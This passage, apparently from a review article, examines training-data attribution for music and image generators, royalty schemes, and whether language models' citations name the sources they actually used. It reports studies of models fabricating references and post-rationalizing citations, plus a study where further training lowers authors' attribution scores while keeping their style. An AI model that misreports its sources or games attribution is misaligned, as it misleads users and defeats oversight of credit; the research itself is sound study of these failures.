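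The subtraction isn't perfect. The lullaby stands out only for song 1, yet half of its score ends up in the global and group parts, because both averages include song 1. Its specific score for song 2 is −1.2, although its original score there was average, so a negative specific score doesn't mean a track made a song less likely. Large clusters reduce both problems. The clusters in the study held 40 outputs on average, but these included up to five versions of the same prompt.

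### How much of a score is shared

Han and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes each of two music generators, MusicGen and InspireMusic, on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks. Each model then generated 480 outputs, from eight prompts in each of 12 genres with five random seeds per prompt. The table gives the global and group parts as percentages of the total variation in the scores. The specific part makes up the rest.

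| Method (global / group) | MusicGen, 0.4B | MusicGen, 3.3B | InspireMusic, 0.5B | InspireMusic, 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient dot product | 10.6 / 21.2 | 13.1 / 15.1 | 36.0 / 11.3 | 40.3 / 11.8 |
| TracIn | 13.5 / 23.9 | 13.9 / 21.4 | 45.4 / 12.8 | 65.1 / 17.3 |
| LoGra | 5.9 / 7.3 | 7.0 / 7.0 | 13.2 / 7.6 | 13.4 / 10.1 |
| TRAK | 3.2 / 3.8 | 2.3 / 3.2 | 4.2 / 4.1 | 3.6 / 4.8 |
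| Expected by chance | 0.2 / 2 | 0.2 / 2 | 0.2 / 2 | 0.2 / 2 |

Less than a fifth of the variation in attribution scores was specific to one output with TracIn on the larger InspireMusic model, compared with 93% with TRAK on the smaller MusicGen model. The higher share doesn't mean TRAK is more accurate. The output-specific variation includes all the noise in the estimates as well as any real influence on a particular song, so about 98% of the variation in purely random scores would also be output-specific.

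Tracks with high global scores had gradients pointing in a direction shared by many of the outputs. Earlier work had blamed global influence on training items with large gradients, but normalising the gradients hardly changed the global share, which fell from 40.3% to 40.1% on the larger InspireMusic model.

### Deleting the data behind each part

To test whether the three parts correspond to real effects, the researchers removed the 3,000 segments (a tenth of the data) with the highest scores at one level and repeated the fine-tuning. They compared the result with a model trained without 3,000 random segments. The table shows how much further the log-probability of the affected outputs fell than it did after random removal, in thousandths per token. Each cell gives the result for the gradient dot product, then for TRAK.

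| Model | Global | Group | Specific |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MusicGen, 0.4B | 1.79 / 3.42 | 1.15 / 3.13 | 5.89 / 7.23 |
| MusicGen, 3.3B | 0.88 / 2.42 | 0.68 / 2.48 | 2.81 / 3.21 |
| InspireMusic, 0.5B | 14.86 / 16.79 | 6.14 / 10.48 | 22.24 / 23.12 |
| InspireMusic, 1.5B | 11.66 / 18.84 | 7.46 / 9.98 | 9.83 / 11.80 |

The global column covers all outputs. The group column gives the extra fall for the targeted cluster compared with the other clusters, and the specific column gives the extra fall for one prompt's outputs compared with the rest of their cluster. The largest figure, 23.12, is a drop of about 2.3% in probability per token.

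All the effects went in the expected direction. For each of the 12 clusters in the smaller MusicGen model, removing the segments that TRAK ranked highest for that cluster hurt it more than any other cluster. The same was true for ten of the 12 clusters in the smaller InspireMusic model. So the group scores identify different data for different kinds of output. But the global part's share of the scores poorly predicts the size of its effect. That share was much smaller for TRAK than for the dot product, yet removing the segments identified by TRAK's global part did more damage than removing those identified by the dot product's.

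The test of specific influence can't show that one song depended on one track, because the researchers removed a tenth of the data and measured five outputs from one prompt. They also didn't run a matched control in which they removed 3,000 segments that merely sounded like the song, so a similarity search might have done just as well.

### Clusters that are not genres

The clusters come from the model's own scores. Two outputs belong together if the same training segments score highly for both, whether or not they sound alike. The clusters match musical style poorly, as measured by genre labels. Depending on the model and method, two outputs in the same cluster shared a genre 9% to 20% of the time, compared with 8.1% by chance. The best match with any audio feature was 28.4%, for a summary of timbre, compared with 11.7% by chance.

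Han and colleagues conclude that the clusters are unrelated to genre or audio features. "Weakly related" would be more accurate, since the highest genre figure is two and a half times the chance level. Still, the clusters clearly don't correspond to genres, and the researchers say they don't know what the clusters represent.

The choice of grouping could change which musicians are paid, even when the influence scores are identical, because the specific part is whatever remains after the group part is removed. When the researchers grouped outputs by score cluster instead of by genre, about half of the 50 tracks with the highest specific influence on an output changed for three of the methods, and 20% to 36% changed for the others.

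### When every song gets the same sources

In the extreme case, the global part is so much larger than the rest that a method returns the same tracks for every song. *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) proposes ways to detect this from the table of scores alone. One is the average absolute correlation between the scores for different outputs, which is 1 if every output produces the same pattern. Another, r₁, measures how much of the table a single pattern can explain when it is only scaled up or down for each output.

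They tried their diagnostics on a piano-music model for which other researchers had already compared four attribution methods with retraining. TRAK had the best linear datamodeling score (0.318) and the lowest average correlation (0.022), while the gradient dot product had the worst score (0.089) and the highest correlation (0.129). Ranking the four methods by either the correlation or r₁ gave the same order as retraining.

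*ARIA* reports that all four of its diagnostics ranked the four attribution methods in the same order as the retraining test, but in its results table, only two did. The other two rated the dot product above gradient cosine, even though gradient cosine did better in the retraining test. With only four methods, a random ordering would also match one time in 24. Random scores would pass these diagnostics easily, because they differ for every output. The diagnostics can therefore identify a useless attribution method but can't show that a method is accurate.

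They did expose a misleading result in a larger audio model. *ARIA* also measures how much the top 300 tracks for an output resemble each other, compared with random groups of 300. For one stage of the model, gradient cosine found tracks whose similarity in timbre was 29.56 standard deviations above the random average. But r₁ was 1.000, meaning the method had found practically the same tracks for every output, so their similarity was not good evidence that the model had learned a particular sound from them. Subtracting the shared pattern lowered the figure to −7.57.

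### Retraining image models without the top-ranked images

Unlike the music study, research on images has compared influence scores with visual similarity. In an early example, *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) trained a model to become worse at producing a picture it had generated, while limiting other changes. They then ranked the training images by how much worse the model had become at representing each one. The idea is similar to DABGO, which also trains on the output.

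They tested the method on 110 pictures from a model trained on about 118,000 captioned photographs. For each picture and method, they removed the top-ranked training images and retrained the model from scratch. Removing the most influential images should raise the model's loss on the picture and change what it generates from the same prompt and random noise. Retraining alone changes that output little.

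| Ranking method | Rise in loss, 500 images removed (thousandths) | Rise in loss, 4,000 removed (thousandths) | Change in pixels, 4,000 removed (hundredths) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Visual similarity (DINO) | 4.8 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| D-TRAK, a variant for image models | 5.4 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Unlearning the picture | 5.6 | 9.8 | 6.1 |

DINO is a general-purpose image network that uses no information about the generator. Yet removing the 4,000 images it ranked as most similar to the output raised the loss above the level for random removal by nearly three-quarters as much as removing the unlearning method's selection, and by more than removing TRAK's. This makes sense if, for example, the output shows a bus and the 4,000 most similar photographs include most of the buses, because removing them then tests the influence of the whole category.

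The DINO ranking also works as a matched control, so the unlearning method's lead over it (9.8 to 8.1, with standard errors of about 0.3) is evidence that the method detects something beyond visual resemblance. But the lead is modest, and D-TRAK did better on the change in pixels.

Wang and colleagues ran a separate test that was more relevant to style. They used models from an earlier benchmark, which four of the five researchers had helped build. Each model had been customised with images of a particular object or by a particular artist, so the main source was known. Unlearning was about as good as similarity search at finding images of objects, but much better at finding artists' works. Similarity search sometimes confused images that shared the output's subject with images that shared its style.

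Unlearning took about two hours per picture for 100,000 training images. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025), the same team cut this to seconds by training a similarity search to predict the rankings from an improved version of unlearning. Retraining Stable Diffusion, a much larger model, required too much computation, so the evidence there shows only that the fast method can predict the slow one's rankings.

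### Newer image results

Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, compared eight methods on three datasets. Their own method, MUCS, also unlearns the picture, but it does so while still training on ordinary data, and it stops once the model does about as badly on the picture as an untrained model. It then uses identical random noise to compare the losses before and after unlearning. When the researchers used different noise, performance fell by 19%, more than after any other change they tried.

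For each of 20 pictures, the researchers removed the 2% of the training data that an attribution method ranked highest, then retrained the model once without those images. They repeated this six times. A score of 0.5 means the pictures changed no more than after random removals, and a score of 1 means they always changed more.

| Ranking by | CIFAR10 (small photographs) | ArtBench10 (artworks) | COCO (captioned photographs) |
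| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class label or caption | 0.566 | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| Visual similarity (DINO) | 0.630 | 0.576 | 0.720 |
| The 2024 unlearning method | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 |
| DAS, an influence method | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |

The labels in ArtBench10 are artistic styles. Removing artworks that shared the picture's style label had barely more effect than removing random ones, probably because most of the style remained: the 2% of the data removed is only about a fifth of one style. But MUCS removed the same number of images and scored 0.843, so it must have found images that mattered much more than other works in the same style. This is the best evidence in either medium that an attribution method can detect more than style.

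The researchers removed the images for all 20 pictures together, so a method could do well by finding images that influence every picture, without matching any of them to the right one. Serrà and colleagues found little overlap between the images chosen for different pictures, which makes this less likely.

Visual similarity nearly matched MUCS on COCO, so its poor performance on artworks doesn't generalise to all images. The near-chance scores of the 2024 method are harder to explain, since it had done well in its creators' tests on similar photographs. It may be very sensitive to its settings, which Serrà and colleagues adjusted only on CIFAR10 when they rebuilt it.

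### Evidence for a royalty claim

In July 2026, a Munich court ruled that Suno's music-generating models had memorised and reproduced six musical works, though the judgment isn't yet final. But a royalty system would also have to deal with songs that reproduce nothing. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds of evidence for such cases.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
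| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity search | The song resembles or reproduces a track | Whether the model used the track |
| Influence estimate | The track contributed to the song through training | Whether the estimate is right, which only retraining can confirm |
| Log of inputs | The system received the recording when it made the song | Whether the recording shaped the song, and what training contributed |

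The result of a similarity search depends on what the search compares. *ARIA* tested three audio encoders with the same scoring rule and found that they favoured different aspects of the music. These differences reflected how the encoders had been trained, so they were not evidence about the music generator.

Kim and colleagues work for Neutune, whose generator, MixAudio, takes recordings as input and logs them. To test whether a logged recording had shaped the result, they replaced it and generated the part again. When they changed the recording meant to set the timbre, similarity to the old one fell from 0.92 to 0.64, about the level for unrelated clips. When they changed the backing music, the harmony followed the new backing and the timbre hardly changed. These results are good evidence that the output depended on the logged recordings.

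A log can still miss material that the model memorised in training. Kim and colleagues searched the training data for close matches to 994 generated parts and found one reproduction whose owner was missing from the log. The model reproduced it again in all eight attempts with the backing music, but in none of eight without it. The true number of reproductions could be higher, because the three listeners, who were co-authors of the paper, checked only the closest matches.

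### How well scores track an artist's contribution

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, ask how accurate an influence score must be before anyone should base royalties on it. They treat an artist's whole catalogue as the source and define the *informativeness* of its score as

Cov(measured contribution, true contribution) / Var(measured contribution).

A score's informativeness is how much the true contribution rises, on average, when the measured contribution rises by one unit. It is 0 for a useless score and normally 1 for a perfect one. The recommended royalty rate is the informativeness divided by a number for how strongly the artist dislikes unpredictable income. If the informativeness is 0.05 and the number for the artist's dislike is 2, the rate is 2.5%, and a fixed fee makes up the rest of the payment.

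To measure true contributions, the researchers fine-tuned an audio model on 22 catalogues and retrained it without each one in turn. No catalogue passed their threshold for royalties at the level of risk aversion they consider typical. At other levels, at most one did, a set of 31 classical tracks, and it passed only with D-TRAK. EK-FAC's scores for what appears to be the same catalogue had the wrong sign. The two methods ranked artists about equally well overall, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about a thousand. In a second experiment with 100 artists and written melodies and harmonies, no artist passed.

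Zhang, Jiang and colleagues conclude that fixed fees are currently better for almost everyone. They base this partly on an economic model, in which they prove that a platform interested only in profit would choose a fixed fee even if attribution were perfect, because artists demand extra money for accepting risk. The model produces royalties only when it also includes a value for matching pay to contribution. Better attribution would therefore not be enough to make companies offer royalties.

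### Incentives for artists and companies

Paying by attribution score could also change how artists behave. Artists who report their own scores can make their income steadier by reporting scores that vary less between outputs but have the same average. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues prove that no contract combining a fixed fee with a royalty can deter this, so someone else must calculate the scores. A high royalty rate can reduce an artist's effort, because it makes more of their income depend on a noisy score. Artists who overestimate how well the system measures their work may put in too much effort, and those who underestimate it may leave.

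Companies that pay people according to attribution scores have an incentive to lower those scores. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) showed with a small text model that ordinary-looking further training can lower them without changing the authors' data or the attribution method. The authors' share of payments fell by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra, but an AI judge still matched the outputs to the right books. The model's accuracy at predicting the authors' text also fell, from 68.1% to 48.4%, so Keating and colleagues are only partly right that the company gets more value from the authors while paying them less. The experiment shows that a model can keep an author's recognisable style while the author's attribution score falls.

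### Whether to pay for influence on a style

One response is to give up on crediting single works and pay for influence on a style. There is a good practical case for this. Removing one song may change nothing if the model can learn the same thing from others, while removing a large group has a measurable effect. Adding up individual scores isn't a substitute for measuring the group, since Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026) note in *SurrogateSHAP* that the sum often underestimates the group's influence. Paying for a style would also fit requests for a picture in the manner of a school of painters. Han and colleagues think global influence fits more closely with a general payment for training, which legal scholars have already proposed.

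It is hard to decide which musicians belong to a style. If membership depends on genre labels or resemblance, musicians whose work the company never used could qualify for payment, and an imitator could earn as much as the artist who invented the sound. If it depends on clusters of influence scores, nobody can yet explain to a musician what the cluster is. Copyright law also generally protects particular expression rather than style, so payment for style would probably need a new legal basis. Equal rates within a style could also drive out distinctive artists. According to Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, these artists often have better alternatives and are the hardest to replace.

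Paying for catalogues avoids some of these problems because the groups are defined by ownership. Lu and colleagues use Shapley values to calculate how much each contributor adds to an image model's overall quality. To avoid retraining the model for every combination of contributors, they generate images from the full model using only the prompts associated with the contributors in that combination. This assumes that the pictures generated for one artist's name would change little if the other artists' works were missing from the training data. If the model had learned most of a painter's style from her imitators, she would still get the credit for the pictures generated under her name.

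## Sources that a model names from memory

Most people don't have the access needed to use influence scores or input logs, but any user can ask a model where it learned something. Suppose a user asks a model with no search tool or documents where it learned about the cracks in the harbour bridge, and it names newspaper B. The model could have arrived at that name in three ways.

- It might *recall* a link between the fact and the source. The link need not come from B's own article. If another website wrote "as B reported", the model could correctly credit B with the story without ever having trained on B.
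- It might *guess* a source that fits the topic and register, since a tabloid is a likely place to read about "bosses" closing a bridge.
- It might *invent* a reference, with a plausible headline, reporter and date that belong to no real article.

### Evidence for each route

In *EconCausal* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning, 19 models tried to name the papers behind 68 published findings without using search. Models with private parameters correctly named the title, journal and at least one author in 22.7% of cases on average, compared with 0.6% for open models. Titles are hard to guess, so most of these successes were probably recall. But individual models were not consistently more likely to predict a finding correctly when they could name its paper, so a model's memory of a finding and its memory of the source seem to be partly separate.

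In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to answer trivia questions and name a Wikipedia article for each answer. 59.6% of its citations were right, compared with only 34.7% of its answers. Wikipedia titles are usually the names of people or things, so the model could often find or guess the right title from the question without knowing the answer.

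*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that ten models fabricated between 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) and 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of their academic references. *GhostCite* (2026) gives a range of 14% to 95% for 13 models. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an invented reference that combined authors, part of a title and a journal from different real works.

Looking up a reference catches most inventions. It doesn't catch a guess, because the guessed source exists and may even support the answer.

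### Teaching a model to cite its training documents

Ordinary training text rarely identifies the document it comes from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) added that information to the training text.

1. They generated 100,000 short documents containing 408,000 facts about invented people, such as "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams." Each fact appeared in only one document.
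2. They gave each document an identifier made from the first three letters of the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".
3. They inserted the identifiers into the documents and continued training an existing model, with 1.1 billion parameters, on all of them.
4. Using half of the documents, they taught the model to answer a question and then cite the identifier of the document that supports the answer.
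5. They tested it on 20,000 questions about the other half. The model had trained on these documents and their identifiers, but had never practised citing them.

The software let the model output only identifiers that existed, so it could not invent one. When the identifier came after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and it cited the right document for 47.3% of those answers.

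The model cited sources poorly when the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model then linked the identifier to the document as a whole and couldn't retrieve it from a single fact. An identifier at the end did work if the model answered and then recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier, but this made answers longer.

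The model also needed training on each document with its sentences in several different orders. Repeating a fact in other random documents improved the answers but not the citations. Documents with more facts were harder to cite.

The identifiers also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises with the average loss per token. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose even without identifiers, because the synthetic documents were so unlike normal writing. Putting an identifier after every sentence raised it most and added about 80% more tokens to the training data. A single identifier at the end, combined with recitation, raised perplexity less.

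The identifiers contained parts of surnames, which might have helped the model guess them from the name in the question, but the surname alone can't explain the citations. There were only 557 surnames, so a typical one was shared by more than 500 documents. Khalifa and colleagues also compared the model's top ten identifiers for 352,000 pairs of questions about different people with the same surname. On average, the two lists shared only 8% of their combined identifiers.

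### Citing real documents without a search

Huang and colleagues tried a similar approach on about 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents, using titles as identifiers. Their simpler method adds the title to the end of each passage. Their fuller method, Active Indexing, also trains the model on 2.75 billion tokens of synthetic questions and answers. Some cover the contents of a named document, while others combine facts from several documents and cite each one.

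The table gives the percentage of citations that were correct for Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4.1, the comparison model, received three examples of how to cite but no extra training.

| Documents | No training on titles | Title after each passage | Active Indexing | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
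| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| Invented documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 | – |

In the first two rows, a citation is correct if the cited document supports the claim. In the last two, the citation must be to the document from which the question was written, which is stricter. GPT-4.1's zero for web pages is not very informative, because a language model made up the titles for many of those pages and GPT-4.1 had no way to produce them from memory.

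Active Indexing clearly helped, but at least about two-thirds of the citations were still wrong. Some errors look like guesses based on a document's title. Asked how Boston was addressing unequal access to communications technology, the model cited a document called "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure" that didn't support its answer. It also gave the correct date of a basketball game in Copenhagen but cited the Wikipedia article on Copenhagen, which doesn't mention the game.

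To measure how much such guessing could explain, Huang and colleagues trained a model on the invented documents alone. They ranked all 6,822 titles by how closely each resembled the question and answer. When the true title was among the closest matches, 55.9% of citations were correct. In the hardest group, where the true title ranked 761st on average, 40.0% were still correct. Title guessing therefore helps but can't account for most of the model's success.

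A model can also learn which title belongs to a document without learning to cite that title for a fact from the document. After repeated training on documents with titles at the end, a model ranked the right title first 74.6% of the time when given the whole document, but only 6.0% of the time when given a question and its own answer. With Active Indexing, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%.

Training on the invented documents also raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 6.7 to 32.2 when the documents had no titles, and to 54.3 when a title followed each passage. It rose less with Active Indexing, to 26.5, perhaps because the synthetic questions and answers were more varied. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56.0% to about 50% with every method.

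### A learned label and a removal effect

These experiments show that a model can learn to associate a fact with a document's identifier. They don't measure whether the answer depended on that document, and neither team reports retraining a model without the documents it cited.

Suppose a model learned about the cracks from A's article during its original training, and the developer later trains it further on B's article with B's identifier attached. The model may now cite B, and B's article supports the answer. But the model would still have mentioned the cracks without B's article, and only the citation would have changed. If the developer had attached B's identifier to A's article by mistake, the model would probably have cited B in that case too.

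Huang and colleagues argue that when a model reproduces a document's identifier, this is evidence that the document supports the fact and that the model learned the fact from it. The second claim doesn't follow for their Wikipedia articles, because Qwen had almost certainly learned many of the same facts before the researchers added any titles. The argument is much stronger for the invented people in Khalifa and colleagues' study. Each fact appeared in only one document, so a model trained without that document could at best have guessed the answer. But the researchers built the corpus that way, and few facts on the real web have only one source.

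### Separating memory from style

Style becomes a serious problem when one identifier covers a whole collection. In *Source Attribution for Large Language Model-Generated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave each of ten fields of physics and computer science its own string of invisible characters and trained models to produce the right string along with their text. GPT-2 identified the right field 74.8% of the time and Llama 2 77.4%, compared with 54.7% and 60.1% respectively for BM25.

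However, the researchers assumed that the collections were dissimilar, and defined an output's source as the collection it correlated with most. GPT-4 received only the generated texts and descriptions of the fields, and its answers matched the researchers' labels 89.6% of the time. It could name up to three fields per text, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the models' accuracy, but the text alone clearly revealed a lot about the field.

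When the researchers deleted the invisible characters and gave GPT-2 the remaining text, it regenerated the right string 71.6% of the time, almost as often as when the characters were included. It could presumably also assign a string to a paragraph that a physicist had written, which would have no source in the training data.

A better test would assign identifiers at random to documents in the same register, so that style gives no clue to the right identifier. Khalifa and colleagues came close to running this test when they replaced the surname identifiers with random eight-digit numbers, although their aim was to compare types of identifier. All the documents used the same few sentence templates, so neither register nor the form of the identifier could help. The model still cited the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers, whereas a random guess would almost never be right. This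 is strong evidence that a model can memorize which identifier goes with which fact.

It doesn't show what happens when memory and style point to different sources, because those documents all had the same style. Testing that would take a crossed design, in which source and style vary independently.

1. Invent 20 news outlets, ten with a plain style and ten in the style of a tabloid. Give each a random identifier made of ordinary words, since Huang and colleagues found numerical identifiers much harder for a model to learn on real documents.
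2. Invent several hundred facts and draw lots to decide which outlet reports each one, so that topic is no guide to the outlet.
3. Train the model on the reports with their identifiers, and teach it to cite using half of the facts.
4. For the other half, ask each question twice, once requesting a plain answer and once a tabloid-style answer.

If the model cites from memory, it should name the outlet that reported the fact whether the requested register is plain or tabloid, but if it cites by style, it should switch between plain outlets and tabloids to match the register. Guessing from register alone would give the right outlet about 10% of the time when the answer's register matched the outlet's, and never when it didn't.

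In another version of the test, two outlets could report the same fact in different registers. A citation to either outlet would then be supported, and the test would show whether the answer's wording determines which one the model credits. No published study seems to have run either crossed version. Passing would show only that a model's citations follow a learned link. Measuring the effect of removing the chosen report would still require retraining the model without it.

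### When a citation counts as testimony

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) argues that a report is testimony for a state only if that state helped to produce the report. A listener learns nothing about today's weather from a recording of someone saying that it is raining, however sincere the speaker was. People often treat a model's statement about its sources as testimony. The natural test is whether the model would have made a different statement if the state had been different and the prompt the same.

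Šekrst writes about models' reports of their inner states, but the argument also applies to sources. The test is whether the model would still have named B if the developer had held back B's article on the bridge. If it would have, perhaps because B is the obvious tabloid, the citation is no evidence that the model learned anything from that article. The citations in Khalifa and colleagues' study would probably pass this test, because a model that had never seen an identifier next to a fact would be unlikely to choose it.

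But "I learned this from B" claims both that training on B's article led the model to name B and that it led the model to its answer. In the example where the model first learned about the cracks from A, only the first claim is true.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, applied this kind of test to a simpler report. Four models answered factual questions with a short document in view, then stated whether each answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. After a model answered but before it reported the source, the researchers edited the stored results of its earlier processing. Replacing the stored results for the document never changed the report. In a separate test, they instead replaced the results for the question and answer with those from another run, which had the same question and answer but a different document. The report then changed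 to match the other run in every case they counted.

So these reports depended on something left over from producing the answer, but it may not have been a record of what the answer depended on. When the document stated that Paris is the capital of France, the models named the document as the source, although they also answered "Paris" when the document was about something else. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that the stored state may record that the evidence was available, that the model used it, or both. The reports also couldn't identify a training document, because the single label "knowledge" covered everything the models had learned in training.

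## Whether retrieval citations name the passage used

Researchers can test whether a citation names the passage an answer depended on by deleting or editing a retrieved passage and asking the question again. This takes seconds and doesn't require retraining the model. If the model always picks the most probable next token, two runs on the same input should also give the same answer, without the random variation that complicates retraining.

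### Correct and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the passage also causally affected the statement. In their example, a model answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that Berlin is the capital, and another states only that Berlin has the best nightlife.

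If the model took the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is correct and faithful. But the model may instead have produced the answer from its training and then cited that document because it agreed, which would make the citation correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*. A model that cites this way might even choose the night-life document because it contains the word "Berlin". A reader can't distinguish a faithful citation from a correct but post-rationalized one by checking the document, because both point to the same text.

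Their definition requires a faithful citation to be correct as well, which excludes a passage that the model misread. If A's article states that the bridge will close for eight months and the model writes "eighteen", the answer may well depend on the article despite contradicting it. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) treat such cases as a reason to look for dependence separately from correctness, since finding the misread passage helps a reader correct the mistake.

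A citation's faithfulness matters most when readers can't easily check the cited passage, as with a long medical or legal document, and trust the answer because it appears to come from that passage.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding irrelevant text to the model's input should not change a faithful citation as long as the answer stays the same. They tested this by planting words from an answer in an unrelated passage.

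1. Ask a question, supply the retrieved passages, and have the model answer with citations.
2. Copy a few words of a cited statement to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. Ask the same question again with the altered passage.
4. Check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that statement.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) reproduced the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one example, they asked a model who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the encyclopedia article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode, which had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

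Wallat and colleagues ran the original test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to ground its answers in documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries with answers in Wikipedia, and a search system supplied five passages for each question. The planted statements were usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".

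The researchers counted only the cases in which the second answer repeated the planted words, which made up 63% to 70% of the total. In those cases, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when they had planted the words in a random document, 57% when they had used a retrieved passage that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% when they had used a passage it had already cited for something else. The gap between 12% and 57% suggests that matching words rarely led to a citation unless the passage also seemed relevant.

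### Asking again without the planted words

These figures don't show how many of the citations the planting caused, because the model might have cited some of the passages anyway. In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan added the missing control. They ran the model on the same input without the planted words and calculated

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them.

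They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Each question came with five passages chosen by BM25, and every sentence of an answer had to end with exactly one citation. They planted whichever four consecutive words of a sentence had the most letters. The first two columns of figures below count only citations attached to the sentence the words came from, while the third counts a citation anywhere in the answer.

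| Dataset | Attributable rate, uncited passage | Attributable rate, passage from another question | Raw rate, passage already cited for another sentence | Control for the raw rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% | 84.1% | 100% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 100% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% | 82.0% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% | 89.6% | 100% |

The control is zero by design for uncited passages, because removing the four planted words restores the original input. The model then repeats its original answer, which did not cite the passage for that sentence. The control had to be measured for passages from other questions, and the model almost never cited one of these without the planted words.

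The raw rates of 79% to 90% come entirely from how the researchers chose the passages, so they aren't evidence of rampant post-rationalization. The model had already cited each passage for another sentence, so it cited them every time even when nothing was planted. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the right sentence, the attributable rates for these passages were 10.6% to 19.7%. This doesn't necessarily undermine the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for a similar case, because they describe looking for citations of the planted statement itself. But they ran no control that would show whether it does.

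Khan and Bhuyan's main result, as they summarise it, is that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions about Wikipedia. That rate fits two of the three Wikipedia datasets, but the combined count for all three is 145 unfaithful sentences out of 1,123, or about one in eight. Adding RAGTruth, which uses other web pages, lowers the rate to 8.6%, although the paper gives a pooled rate of 10.7%. The large difference between datasets is a good reason not to treat any single rate as a property of the model.

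It is hard to say why Command R+ moved its citations so much more often, because the two studies used different models, prompts and counting rules. They also planted different words. Command R+ marks the exact phrase each citation covers, so Wallat and colleagues could plant that phrase. The other study planted the four longest words in a row, which may miss the key fact.

### Search agents trained on correct answers

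Some models learn to search through reinforcement learning that rewards them when a program finds that their final answer matches a reference. Khan and Bhuyan compared three such models, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model all three started from. The table gives the attributable rates for uncited passages.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
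| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents clearly improved on the base model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did worse by 3.0 percentage points (95% interval: 1.2 to 4.8). This isn't surprising, since a reward for correct answers doesn't penalize the agent for citing the wrong passage.

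The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about seven points. With a base rate of 14%, an agent could have cut the rate by a third without the researchers noticing. RAGTruth had the most sentences and provides stronger evidence. Its intervals rule out a fall of more than 0.7 points from the 2.9% base rate for every agent.

All the models received the same five passages during the test, which made the comparison fair but prevented the agents from using the search skills they had learned. Search-R1 output "I don't know" for 52% of the QAMPARI questions, against 37% for the base model, so the rates come from somewhat different sets of questions. The study also included no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the extra training.

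### What a moved citation shows

Planting a few words can change which passage the model cites. Whether that change shows post-rationalization depends on what else the words did.

Some of the cited passages may have offered real support for the answer. A passage that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", after a long description of the Joker, comes close to answering the question. The model also had instructions to answer using only the passages, so citing one that contained the answer's wording could count as following them. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading but did not check by hand how often it applied. The reading is less convincing for a phrase like "Emperor penguin", which contains no claim.

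A second possibility is that the model did take its wording from the altered passage the second time. The moved citation would then be faithful to the second answer but reveal little about the first. To test this, one could leave the planted words in place and change the actor's name throughout the article about Ledger. If the answer gave the new name but still cited the cartoon, the citation would clearly name the wrong source.

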